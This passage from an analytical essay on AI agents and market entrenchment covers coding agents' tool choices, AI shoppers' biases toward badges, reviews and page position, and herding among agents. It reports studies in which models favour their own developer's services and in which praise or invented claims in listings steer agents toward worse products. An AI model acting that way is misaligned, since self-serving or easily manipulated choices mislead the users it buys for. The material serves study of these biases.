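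Several other causes could produce the same growth. React led long before coding agents existed, and its users had already produced components and tutorials that make it more useful, which is the kind of increasing return Arthur modelled. OpenAI's guide to prompting GPT-5 also suggests React and Next.js, a framework based on React, for web interfaces. Vercel, the company behind Next.js, publishes instruction files that help agents write good React code. These would all help React even if every library appeared equally often in a model's training data.

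Raw growth can also be misleading. According to Malo and colleagues, the number of new public repositories on GitHub rose by 67 per cent in a year, so the number of new React projects could rise by two thirds without increasing React's share. They found that the shares of programming languages on GitHub had started to change before coding agents arrived.

TypeScript may have an advantage for agents because its compiler reports many mistakes before the program runs, and the agent can use these reports to correct its code. If so, a rise in TypeScript use would partly reflect quality. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also runs in an environment where TypeScript is already installed, which removes a possible source of failure.

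It would be useful to compare new projects where a developer asked for React with those where the agent chose the interface library unprompted, but public code rarely records the difference. Claude Code did abandon Redux, long the standard companion to React, while continuing to work in React. A developer can replace a small library in an afternoon, but changing the interface library means rewriting most of a website. Any entrenchment is therefore likely to be strongest in the parts of a project that everything else depends on.

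### Does the next model pick the same tools more often?

Amplifying's repeated tests of Claude models are the closest evidence on this step. For connecting a Next.js project to its database, Sonnet 4.5 picked Prisma in 11 of 14 answers. Opus 4.5 picked it in 6 of 15, and Opus 4.6 picked Drizzle in all 15. Prisma appeared in 2019 and Drizzle in 2022. Ong and Vikati call newer models' preference for newer tools the recency gradient and suggest that newer training data explains it.

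Recent data can favour a challenger even when the incumbent has more projects overall. Suppose 8,000 public projects use the incumbent and 4,000 use the challenger. If 6,000 of the incumbent's projects started more than a year ago and all of the challenger's started in the past year, the challenger has 4,000 of the past year's 6,000 projects. A model picks a tool partly from the files around it. A new project uses current versions of its frameworks, so its files resemble those of recent projects more than old ones, and the model is likely to pick the challenger.

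Under these conditions, retraining amplifies a tool's growth rather than its existing size. A challenger benefits while it is rising, and may in turn be hard to displace once most recent projects use it. But it must first win a good share of recent projects without much help from agents. Zustand, Vitest and Drizzle had established followings among developers before Claude Code began to prefer them, and an unknown tool would not get that help.

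Training dates do not fully explain Amplifying's results, however. Amplifying later listed August 2025 as the training cutoff for Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so the swing from Prisma to Drizzle occurred among models with the same cutoff. Those models may have learned from different mixtures of data, or Anthropic may have changed their preferences in later stages of training. Opus 4.8, whose data run to January 2026, sometimes picked Prisma again. The whole pattern also comes from one project.

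In June 2026 Amplifying gave the February requests to Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. If the loop were strong, the earlier winners should have extended their leads. Of the 19 categories it compared, 13 kept the same winner with Fable 5. Two of those winners were custom code, and only three of the other eleven gained share: GitHub Actions (from 94 to 100 per cent), Stripe (91 to 100) and the package installer pnpm (56 to 67). Zustand, a winner in February, fell from 65 to 47 per cent, behind another library, TanStack Query. LaunchDarkly, the incumbent for feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on and off), fell from 21 per cent to none, while PostHog rose from 4 to 27 per cent.

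Much of the remaining change came from agents writing custom code instead of using products. Custom code made up 21.4 per cent of Fable 5's picks and 20.5 per cent of Opus 4.8's, compared with 11 per cent of Sonnet 4.5's. Fable 5 wrote its own cache (a store for data that a program will soon need again) 57 per cent of the time, while Sonnet 4.5 never did.

The incumbents look different when custom code is excluded from the totals. The last two columns below count only answers in which the agent used an existing tool.

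| Tool and job | All picks, February | All picks, Fable 5 | Existing tools only, February | Existing tools only, Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, error tracking | 63% | 47% | 81% | 82% |
| Resend, email | 63% | 52% | 80% | 79% |
| Tailwind CSS, page styling | 68% | 63% | 83% | 83% |
| Redis, caching | 42% | 21% | 52% | 50% |

These products lost picks to code that the model wrote itself, and hardly any to rival products. Their position among products stayed almost the same, so there was neither the rise expected from a strong loop nor a sign of new competition. Some of the percentages are based on small counts, such as Redis's 50 per cent, which represents 6 picks out of 12.

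Custom code weakens a loop between products because it doesn't add to any product's download or import count. It could start another loop, in which public projects fill with handwritten caches and the next model becomes even more likely to write them. The incumbents may still regain these customers. Of Fable 5's 163 custom features, 53 came with a note naming a product to switch to later, and the notes for all 16 of its handwritten caches named Redis. In one case, the agent wrote its own login system because only a person could create the Supabase account it needed.

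Market data do not yet show a broad move away from buying software. Malo and colleagues report that packaged software rose from 46 to almost 50 per cent of American software investment between 2022 and 2025, while the share developed in-house fell slightly. That measure values in-house software by developers' pay, so it would not count the extra software that the same staff produce with agents. In a 2026 McKinsey survey, 32 per cent of respondents said their organisation had decided against at least one purchase because it could build the feature with coding agents.

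Agents now write more of the code that could feed the loop, however strong the loop is today. Malo and colleagues counted 16.5 million public commits that credited an AI tool in September 2026, about 20 times as many as a year earlier. That month, people asked only 986 questions on the programming site Stack Overflow, an important source of human advice, down from a monthly average of 112,934 in 2022. Earlier models could learn about a new tool from thousands of people who had struggled with it, but later models may have to learn more from code that agents wrote.

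### Models that favour their own company's services

A model may also pick a service because the model's developer sells it. This bias needs no feedback from past choices, and it can favour a product that is not the market leader. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) measured it with 20 Python programming scenarios that required an outside service that several companies offer, such as speech recognition or file storage.

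They tested ten models with links to Google, OpenAI, Amazon, IBM or Alibaba, and used models from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI as controls. The bias is the difference between how often a model picked its own company's services and how often the controls did on the same tasks. If every model chose Amazon for storage because Amazon is popular, Amazon's model would have a bias of zero.

| Model | Bias when writing separate pieces of code | Bias when building a ten-file project as an agent |
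|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 18.8 points | 39.2 points |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 12.2 points | 30.8 points |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (OpenAI) | 7.9 points | 18.2 points |

Six of the ten models had a statistically significant bias when they wrote separate pieces of code, and all seven that also worked as agents had a positive bias when they did so. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked Google's services less often than the controls did when it wrote separate pieces of code, but 16.3 points more often when it worked as an agent. Showing a model the alternatives in its prompt did not reliably reduce the bias.

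Early choices also influenced later ones. The last four files in each project had no technical need to use the same company as the first. When Gemini 2.5 Flash chose a Google service in the first file, it chose Google services 90 per cent of the time in those four. To test whether the first file was the cause, Catal and colleagues gave three models a first file that used a particular company's service. The models mostly used the same company in the later files, and did so more often when that company had developed the model. A choice loop can therefore form within a single project, before any retraining.

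The services were comparable but not identical, so some picks may reflect differences in fit. A company may also have trained its model on more of its own documentation. Catal and colleagues measured the choices but did not investigate whether anyone intended them.

They did not test Anthropic's models, but *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (Ong, 2026) gave Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code the same 60 requests in 12 categories. The categories included feature flags and JavaScript runtimes (programs that run JavaScript code) because OpenAI had bought Statsig, a feature-flag product, and Anthropic had bought Bun, a runtime. For feature flags, Codex chose Statsig in 27 per cent of answers, while Claude Code mentioned it in 28 per cent and never chose it. For runtimes, Claude Code chose Bun in 19 of 30 answers and Codex chose it in 4.

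Both gaps are in the direction expected if ownership influenced the agents' choices, but large gaps also occurred where ownership wasn't a factor. When asked where to run code close to users, Codex chose Cloudflare Workers in 49 per cent of answers and Claude Code chose it in 9 per cent, though neither AI company owns Cloudflare. Because the comparison has only two agents and no neutral control, it can't show which agent departs from the usual choice.

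Provider bias could divide a market by which agent each developer uses, and it may help a challenger when the incumbent belongs to another company. It would work more like entrenchment if one agent wrote most of the public code, because every company's models would then learn that agent's habits. Claude Code accounts for 87 per cent of the AI-credited public commits that Malo and colleagues counted, but its share of all AI-written public commits is probably lower because many uses of other agents leave no credit line.

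## Do AI buyers favour incumbent sellers?

AI buyers favour sellers with many reviews, a familiar name or a marketplace's badge, all of which incumbents tend to have. They also favour sellers for reasons unrelated to past sales, such as appearing in the top row of the page or replying quickly. Some of these advantages help a seller more than halving its price would. But most experiments measured these preferences in a single round of buying, and whether they grow into a choice loop depends largely on how the marketplace awards badges and positions.

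### A shop with shuffled shelves

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built ACES, a mock online shop for AI agents. An agent sees eight products in two rows of four, each with a price, a star rating and a number of reviews, and puts one in the cart. The researchers tell it to choose something that would suit a typical person. They copied the products from Amazon, in eight categories from toothpaste to washing machines.

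In one experiment, only the products' positions changed. An even split would have given each product 12.5 per cent of sales, but Claude Sonnet 4 chose the same Fitbit watch 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25 per cent of the time. Some products sold nothing, including the Amazon Basics stapler, so a well-known name did not guarantee sales. These shares alone don't show a bias towards incumbents, because the winners may have been better value.

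During the study, Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final version, and the researchers tested it in the same shop. The most purchased toilet paper changed from Cottonelle to Angel Soft, and the most purchased office lamp changed too. One Fitbit model's market share fell by 25 percentage points. The preview had slightly favoured products in the bottom row, while the final version favoured those in the top row. A product can therefore lose its lead among AI buyers when a model is updated, even if neither the product nor its rivals change, and the update would affect everyone who shops with that model at once.

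### What each advantage is worth in money

To separate the causes, Allouah and colleagues made 500 versions of the page in each category, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges, including "Overall Pick", the marketplace's own recommendation. They then fitted a model in which each product has a score, and the odds that an agent picks product A over product B are e raised to the power of A's score minus B's.

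The score also depends on price, so any advantage can be expressed as the price rise that would cancel it. With Claude Sonnet 4, for example, doubling a product's reviews adds 0.415 × ln 2, or 0.29, to its score, and raising its price by 19 per cent subtracts the same amount. The table shows how much more a seller could charge without losing sales. The last row extends the same estimates to a tenfold difference.

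| Advantage | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | 113% | 91% | 17% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| 0.1 more stars | 35% | 67% | 28% |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |
| Ten times as many reviews | 80% | 187% | 69% |

Reviews are the clearest advantage for an incumbent, because they accumulate with sales. On these estimates, a newcomer with the same rating but a tenth of the incumbent's reviews would have to charge 41 to 65 per cent less to sell equally well. Agents may have good reason to favour products with more reviews, since a rating based on 1,000 reviews is more reliable than one based on 100.

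A good position on the page helped any product placed there, but the agents preferred different columns, so no position was best for all of them. A "Sponsored" label lowered sales slightly, by as much as a price rise of roughly 9 to 17 per cent would.

Rewording a product's title can help any seller. When GPT-4.1 rewrote one product's title without inventing features, the product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude as the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Three quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points.

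### Familiar names

An agent may prefer a brand because it sells well or because the model recognises its name. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) calls these popularity bias and familiarity bias, and points out that established brands may also have better quality control.

In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) isolated the effect of brand names by showing three models ten skincare products with identical prices, ratings, reviews and ingredients. One product had a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented names. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials.

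A small advantage was enough to overcome this preference. In head-to-head comparisons, the invented brand won half the time if it had about 0.075 more stars, 1.6 times as many reviews or a 7.3 per cent lower price. Claude Sonnet was less responsive to these advantages than the other models. With the smallest rating advantage tested, it chose the invented brand 22 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for GPT-4o mini. Across all conditions, brand explained 1.2 per cent of the variation in rankings, while price, rating and reviews explained 82.4 per cent.

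The name therefore matters mainly when products are otherwise equal. But a real newcomer seldom has as many reviews as CeraVe, and the ACES estimates suggest that having fewer reviews would hurt it far more than having an unfamiliar name.

Models also have preferences among shops and publications. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models equivalent items attributed to different sources. The larger models had strong preferences and ranked the sources similarly. Some preferences were sensible. Best Buy, an electronics retailer, won 97 per cent of comparisons when the product was electronic and 51 per cent when it was food.

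Frequent mentions in training data do not fully explain such preferences. Khan and colleagues counted how often news outlets appeared alongside the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten collections of training text. Some outlets with high counts ranked low, and vice versa. It is therefore too simple, at least for news, to assume that retraining favours a seller merely for being mentioned more often. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) warns that the results of AI-mediated choices could feed back into training, but the effect would also depend on how the new text describes each brand.

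### Claims that any seller can write

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured what a sentence in a product description is worth. Starting with pairs of headphones that had the same price, rating and specifications, they added a sentence to one description and raised that product's price until agents chose it only half the time. The table shows how much the price had risen by that point.

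| Added claim | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular choice | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Over 1,000 customers | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Bestseller, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| Number one bestseller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.1% |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6% | 0% | 0% |

If sellers are honest, claims about customer numbers help incumbents and do almost nothing for a seller with 1,000 customers. With GPT-4o and Llama, the value of the claim jumps between 1,000 and 10,000 customers, which resembles the S-shaped response that allows lock-in. But the longer claims also call the product a bestseller, so the number may not cause the jump.

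These effects are much smaller than the badge's effect in ACES, partly because the studies were designed differently. When two products are otherwise identical, a small price gap is almost the only thing an agent can judge by. GPT-4o chose the more expensive of two identical products only 1 per cent of the time when the price gap was 10 per cent. The products in ACES differed in many ways, so price mattered less. Agents may also trust a marketplace's recommendation more than a seller's description of itself.

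Dishonest sellers can make the same claims. Chu and Hou added marketing language with invented clinical evidence to one unknown brand's description, and the real brand's share of recommendations fell from 100 to about 20 per cent. When all nine unknown brands used such language, the claims no longer distinguished any of them and the real brand's share recovered to 94 per cent, which suggests that competition in wording can restore an incumbent's lead.

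Agents that choose software tools also respond to praise. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), combining several kinds of praise in one listing raised a tool's share by 43 points with one small model and 44 points with another. DeepSeek-V3 chose a worse tool, which returned five results instead of ten, 98 per cent of the time when it was praised.

### The first offer wins

When sellers are also agents, speed matters more than reputation. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents look for restaurants or building contractors, ask businesses' agents about prices and services, and accept an offer. Customers' agents accepted the first proposal 60 to 100 per cent of the time and rarely accepted the third. GPT-4.1 compared offers most when hiring contractors, but it still took the first proposal 60 per cent of the time and the third 13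 per cent.

This gives fast businesses an advantage that does not depend on past sales, so a newcomer can have it on its first day. A large incumbent might still be able to afford faster systems. Bansal and colleagues note that a business would gain more by replying sooner than by improving what it sells, so the advantage doesn't favour quality.

Some businesses falsely claimed to have 50,000 satisfied customers. This had little effect on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, but GPT-4o and two small open models paid more to businesses that used tactics like this. Newer models may therefore be harder to influence with false claims of popularity, although they might still respond to counts and badges that a marketplace supplies.

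### From a single purchase to a loop

In all the experiments so far, one purchase had no effect on the next. The ACES estimates allow a rough calculation of what would happen if it did.

In the fitted model, the odds that an AI buys one of two otherwise equal products over the other are the ratio of their review counts raised to a power, which is 0.42 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.74 for GPT-4.1. If product A has four times as many reviews as product B, Claude buys A 1.8 times as often as B, Gemini twice as often and GPT-4.1 2.8 times as often. If customers review both products at the same rate, A gains reviews less than four times as fast as B, so the ratio of their review counts shrinks.

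Review counts alone would therefore not lock in a worse product, although correction could be slow. When the two products are nearly level, these powers equal the weight on past choices. Halving a small gap would take about three times as many sales with Claude, four times with Gemini and 14 times with GPT-4.1.

A badge works differently because only one product has it. Suppose a marketplace gives its badge each month to the previous month's bestseller, and the badge has the same effect as in ACES, where it multiplies a product's odds of being chosen by 2.9 with Claude, 2.2 with GPT-4.1 and 6.7 with Gemini.

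Suppose agents would choose A over B 70 per cent of the time if neither had a bestseller badge, but B has the badge. Claude buys B 55 per cent of the time and Gemini 74 per cent, so B remains the bestseller and keeps the badge, and the worse product is locked in. GPT-4.1 buys B only 49 per cent of the time, so A soon takes over the badge and its share rises to 84 per cent.

The loop becomes stronger if the marketplace also puts the bestseller in the top row. ACES shuffled the page, so position was arbitrary, but on a page sorted by sales, position indicates popularity. The table shows how often agents would have to prefer a rival to the current bestseller, on equal terms, for the rival to overtake it.

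| What the bestseller gets | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badge | 74% | 69% | 87% |
| Badge and top row, with the rival in the bottom row | 91% | 86% | 90% |

This calculation assumes that every buyer uses the same model, that the effects stay constant, and that sales alone determine the badge. If the badge also depended on returns or ratings, the better product would have another way to win it. A mixture of models, or a model update like Gemini's, could also break the loop.

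Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a market in which a marketplace and six sellers learned by trial and error over 20,000 rounds. Purchases followed a formula based on published measurements of AI biases, including those from ACES. The marketplace learned to rank products by what sellers paid, and the average benefit to consumers, measured as product quality minus price, fell by 37 per cent compared with a market ranked by quality. When the ranking favoured payments, the worst seller's share of sales rose from 5.5 to 18.6 per cent. The simulation shows how paid positions can help worse sellers, but it does not test a popularity loop because past sales had no direct effect on the buyer.

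Ezaki and colleagues came closer to testing this with a freight market simulated over 30 days, in which some carriers began with up to 180 reviews and others with none. Buyers rushed to one carrier on the first day, but the rush partly faded. Carriers could handle only a limited load each day, and those with too many requests raised their prices. A carrier that received three times as many requests as it could handle charged 20 per cent more the next day.

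The price rises led agents to try cheap carriers with no reviews, and within 30 days those carriers' ratings reflected their true reliability. Showing agents how popular each carrier was had no clearly detectable effect. Ezaki and colleagues describe the result as a contest between ratings, which help the early favourite, and congestion, which works against it. But unreliable carriers performed no worse than reliable ones in the simulation, so it could not measure the harm from a wrong choice. Congestion also would not protect newcomers in markets for products such as software, where one more customer doesn't crowd out another.

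### Agents that hire agents

Agents can also hire one another for work such as coding or data analysis, where a new provider has to win its first job without a track record. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent's reputation score separately from the amount of evidence behind it. In the model, both attract customers, so a newcomer with five perfect reviews gets less work than an established agent with 500.

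This disadvantage can also discourage established agents from cheating. Suppose an established agent earns $100 a week and a new one earns $20, rising steadily to $100 over 20 weeks. If the established agent cheats its customers out of $500 and returns under a new name, it loses about $800 while it rebuilds its record, so cheating isn't worthwhile. If the marketplace helps newcomers reach full earnings in ten weeks, the loss falls to $400 and cheating pays. Measures that help honest newcomers can therefore also help dishonest agents that keep changing their names, unless the marketplace makes new identities costly or requires a deposit.

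In *Anduin*, a buyer with no payment history sees no ratings for any provider. The paper suggests that such buyers could start from curated lists of approved providers. If those lists contain mostly established providers, the buyers' first payments would go mostly to incumbents, and their later recommendations would build on those payments.

In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) ran a market of this kind for 24 rounds with 25 agents, built on five models with five different skills. Each agent posted tasks, bid on other agents' tasks and chose contractors by price, proposal and payment history. The agent that posted a task judged the result and could pay as little as half the price. Every six rounds, the researchers removed the poorest agent and added a copy of the richest.

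Trade became less concentrated over time and involved more pairs of agents. Agents often hired those that had hired them, but no small group of contractors took over the market. The fall in concentration may be partly arithmetic, since concentration tends to look high when there have been only a few trades. All the agents also started with equal money and no record, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a newcomer fares against an established rival.

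The payment histories were an imperfect guide to quality. Clients underpaid for 14 per cent of the adequate work, and payment was only weakly related to quality for partly successful work. An honest contractor could therefore have a poor record because of its clients' mistakes.

When Liu and colleagues showed agents which model each potential partner ran on, trade between different models fell sharply, with no general improvement in quality or wealth. If most agents in a real market ran on one model, a preference for partners on the same model could favour contractors built on it even if others were better.

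### How much do agents buy?

Agents still do a small part of people's shopping. LaMontagne's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* describes the technology as early-stage and cites an estimate that the market will reach $175 billion by 2030. Affonso reports that more than 700 million people a week have access to ChatGPT's shopping features, and that 250 million customers have used Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. Neither of Affonso's figures shows how many purchases agents make.

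Affonso argues that competition law has a gap here. Collusion cases usually require evidence that companies coordinated, but in the simulation the marketplace and the sellers never communicated. Each learned separately to take advantage of the same weaknesses in the buyer.

Who controls the agent may matter as much as the agent's biases. LaMontagne distinguishes agents that a marketplace provides from agents that users bring, and warns that a marketplace's own agent may never show a competitor's better product. In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily barred the AI company Perplexity from using its shopping agent on Amazon, after allegations that it had accessed the site without permission.

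An outside agent might choose a different seller than the marketplace does. Khan and colleagues asked models to choose among several Amazon sellers of the same product and compared their choices with those of the Buy Box, Amazon's algorithm for picking the default seller. The models gave more weight to price and ratings, while the Buy Box strongly favoured products that Amazon sold or shipped itself. Shoppers who can use only the marketplace's agent may lose access to an outside agent's recommendation.

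## Which agent designs weaken the loop?

Designs that give an agent its own evidence, such as a test it can run or a record of options it has tried, weaken the loop most reliably. Telling an agent to resist the crowd also reduces copying, but the agent then rejects good advice along with bad. An agent's builder can't change a marketplace's badges or sorting, but can decide when the agent sees popularity cues, how much weight they get, and how often the agent tries something else.

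### Judging before looking

In the simplest design, the agent scores the options before it sees any counts and updates its scores afterwards. The order matters because counts can sway an agent at every step. In the song experiment, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned popularity in every reasoning log that Hashemi and colleagues collected.

Merely having an agent answer alone first does little to stop it from adopting its peers' wrong answer. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, had four small open models answer 2,500 multiple-choice questions alone. They then showed each model the answers of six invented peers and asked again, with the model's first answer still in the conversation. When three peers were right and the others gave three different wrong answers, the models abandoned 15.6 per cent of their correct answers. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, they abandoned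 62.9 per cent.

Unanimous peers who were right helped much less. With them, models corrected 51.5 per cent of their wrong answers, up from 32.7 per cent. Part of this gap is probably because the questions a model got wrong were harder, and because the peers gave no reasons, which might have helped.

Peers that gave wrong answers also made the models' mistakes more alike. Of the answers that were wrong from the start, 56.8 per cent changed to the peers' wrong answer. In a market, shared mistakes all add to one product's count, whereas scattered mistakes partly cancel out.

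Models were more likely to keep their first answer when they wrote out their reasoning. When they worked step by step in both rounds, they abandoned 36.5 per cent of their correct answers after their peers unanimously gave a wrong one, compared with 63.9 per cent without step-by-step reasoning. These figures include tests in which one peer had a title such as "team leader". But the models also corrected fewer of their own mistakes. Qu and colleagues suggest that a model relies on its earlier reasoning whether or not that reasoning was sound.

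The design also takes more time and computing power, because an agent that can't use counts to shortlist hundreds of products must find another way to do it.

### What a thousand similar choices are worth

Once the agent has its own scores, it needs to decide how much the count should change them. Choices by agents that share a model, training data or a popularity cue repeat much of the same evidence. If any two choices have correlation r, then n of them are worth

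n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent choices. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short derivation. Suppose each choice is right with probability p. The share of right choices among n independent ones has variance p(1 − p)/n. Correlation adds a term for every pair of choices, which multiplies the variance by 1 + (n − 1)r. The formula gives the number of independent choices that would have the same variance.

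| Correlation between choices | 10 choices are worth | 1,000 choices are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.96 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

*Odds Law* (2026) points out that choices with a correlation of r are never worth more than 1/r independent choices, however many there are. At a correlation of 0.5, 1,000 choices are worth about two independent ones.

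Measured correlations are often this high. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) had five models judge software packages and found a correlation of about 0.52 among their judgments, so the five were equivalent to about 1.6 independent judges. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 among three trading signals from language models. The majority signal was right 59.9 per cent of the time, about as often as a single signal, whereas the majority of three independent signals would have been right 64.9 per cent of the time.

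The formula describes how much the share of right choices varies, so it is only a rough guide to the odds that an option is better. *Unanimously Bullish* models correlated votes by drawing one accuracy for the whole group, which is then each vote's chance of being right. Suppose 1,000 agents all choose database A, their average accuracy is two thirds, and r is 0.5. The model then puts the odds that A is better at about 20 to 1. Two independent choices would give odds of 4 to 1, and 1,000 independent choices would give a 302-digit number to 1. An agent whose own tests are right two thirds of the time could overturn odds of 20 to 1 with five contrary results, but no realistic amount of testing could overturn the 302-digit odds.

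The builder has to estimate r from agents' mistakes on tasks with known answers, not from how often they agree, because agents also agree when one option is plainly better. An estimate from agents working alone will be too low for a market where agents see each other's choices. If the builder sets r too high, the agent gives good evidence too little weight. A 600 to 400 split among 1,000 independent choosers is strong evidence, but an agent that assumes r is 0.5 would treat it as about 1.2 choices against 0.8.

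### Rules that make an agent explore

Discounting keeps an agent from trusting the crowd too much, but it doesn't produce evidence about options nobody has tried. An exploration rule, which is a short piece of ordinary code, produces that evidence by picking the option, while the language model carries out the task.

The best-known rule is the upper confidence bound (UCB), which works like the optimistic agents' scores in the bandit model. *Spotlight* (2026), a system for training image-generating models, uses a typical version, which gives each option the score

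average + c × √(ln(N + 1) / n).

As in those scores, n is the number of trials of the option. N is the total number of trials across all options, and c sets how much to explore. An untried option has an infinite score, so the rule tries every option once. *Spotlight* calculates the average and n from recent results only, which would also suit products that improve or decline.

Suppose A has worked in 1 of 3 projects and B in 14 of 20, and c is 1. A scores 0.33 + √(ln 24 / 3), or 1.36, and B scores 0.70 + √(ln 24 / 20), or 1.10. The rule picks A, while a greedy agent would pick B. If A fails, its score drops to 1.15 and the rule tries it again. If A fails again, its score drops to 1.01 and the rule returns to B.

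Thompson sampling explores by chance instead. It keeps a range of plausible success rates for each database, draws one rate at random from each range, and picks the database with the higher draw. If it starts with every rate equally likely, A's range is wide and centred on 40 per cent, and B's is narrower and centred on 68 per cent. If it draws 71 per cent for A and 66 per cent for B, it picks A. With these records, it picks A about 12 per cent of the time, and less often if A keeps failing.

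An agent can easily try each of two databases once, but trying every listing in a marketplace with thousands would take far more work and would also reward sellers who list the same product under many names. A builder would need to screen the options first.

Several systems from 2026 improve exploration without retraining the language model. Choi and colleagues tested an outside rule that uses the same information as the agents they had asked to explore. The rule estimates how useful each peer will be for the current question and adds a bonus for peers it has rarely tried in similar situations. Agents that followed the rule picked good peers more often than agents that chose at random, while agents left to themselves had not always beaten random choice. The advantage remained after the researchers stopped updating the rule and carried over to a new set of questions. Even GPT-5 did better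 with the rule.

*OLIVIA* (2026) places a similar rule between a model and its possible actions. *CB-Orchestrator* (2026) uses such a rule to choose a workflow for each task. Its version of UCB beat both a version without the exploration bonus and two standard UCB methods, which explored too poorly to learn steadily. The bonus mattered more when the system could pick the same workflow repeatedly, as a shopping agent can with a product.

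### Why a higher temperature is a poor substitute

Raising the temperature adds randomness to each word of a model's answer, but different words may express the same choice, such as "install PostgreSQL" and "add PostgreSQL". *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) compared temperatures with exploration rules on a bandit problem with 500 choices per run, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

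| Method | Choices of the best option | Runs that never chose the best option in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 82.4% | 1.1% |
| Thompson sampling | 74.3% | 0% |
| Greedy rule | 51.5% | 46.5% |
| Llama, temperature 0 | 10.0% | 90% |
| Llama, temperature 1 | 13.1% | 85% |
| Llama, temperature 1.5 | 67.5% | 0% |
| Llama with DORA | 70.3% | 0% |

The highest temperature ended the lock-in here and came close to DORA, but the model also produced more invalid answers and did not exploit the best option consistently. In the two-planet game, Wang and colleagues found that the models' rigid strategy mostly survived higher temperatures. Hashemi and colleagues tested a lower temperature, which did not reduce herding, but did not test a higher one.

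Random choices also make a poor record for other agents, because an observer who sees that an agent picked A can't tell whether the agent had a reason.

DORA has the model list several actions, discards those it has already tried in the same situation, and scores the rest by the probability the model assigns them. The model or a schedule then sets how strongly to favour the highest-scoring action. On a set of text adventure games, DORA raised the score of a small Qwen model from 31.4 to 45.5 per cent. It might work less well for choosing products. A familiar brand would probably score higher because it appears more often in the model's training data, and an agent shouldn't avoid a good product just because it has bought it before.

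### Longer shortlists, reasoning and stronger models

In the song experiment, letting agents read 12 songs instead of 4 cut divergence by more than a third, but unpredictability fell only from 2.4 to 2.0 percentage points. Relative to isolated agents, it rose from 8.6 to 13 times as high, because groups of isolated agents became more alike too. The longer shortlist also gave agents three times as many lyrics to read.

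Reasoning had a larger effect. The roughly threefold gap in divergence between non-reasoning and reasoning models persisted when agents could read 12 songs. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) asked 12 open models questions with a right answer and showed them a wrong answer that seven peers had all given. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3 per cent of the time when they answered immediately and 6.7 per cent when they reasoned first.

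Yet less herding did not ensure that groups corrected themselves, possibly because a wrong majority can survive a large fall in conformity. In the earlier example from De Marzo and colleagues' formula, the model leaned towards A, but the group started out on B. With a β (the pull of the majority) of 2, the group stayed about 94 per cent B. With a β of 3, it would settle at about 99 per cent B, and it would return to A only with a β below about 1.7. A builder could therefore cut β by a third, from 3 to 2, and B would still lead by a wide margin.

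Larger models do not necessarily conform less. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) found no relation between size and conformity across 23 open models. Models that knew more did conform less, and across 57 academic subjects the correlation between accuracy and conformity was −0.92. This suggests that agents will conform more on products released after their training data ends, which they know least about.

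### The price of resistance

Hussain and Nielbo measured the downsides of making a model harder to sway. Resistance is the share of correct answers a model keeps when its peers unanimously give a wrong one. Receptivity is the share of wrong answers it corrects when its peers unanimously give the right one. They tested six methods on three sets of questions: MMLU (general knowledge), GPQA (difficult science) and SimpleQA (short facts). The table shows changes in percentage points for four of the methods.

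| Method | MMLU resistance | MMLU receptivity | GPQA resistance | GPQA receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a peer with a different wrong answer | +1.5 | −3.7 | −0.7 | −3.7 |
| Ask the model to reflect | +7.9 | −15.3 | +8.3 | −16.0 |
| Tell it to change its answer only for a reason it can name | +4.9 | −10.7 | +4.6 | −11.2 |
| Ask it to reason step by step | +2.6 | +2.2 | +4.7 | −10.0 |

On each set of questions, the methods that demanded an immediate answer and the version that used no method fell close to a single downward line, so each gained resistance only by losing receptivity. Hussain and Nielbo wrote the third method in the table to avoid this trade-off, but it did not. An agent in the conversation can't tell a confident wrong peer from a confident right one, so any instruction about how to treat peers applies to both.

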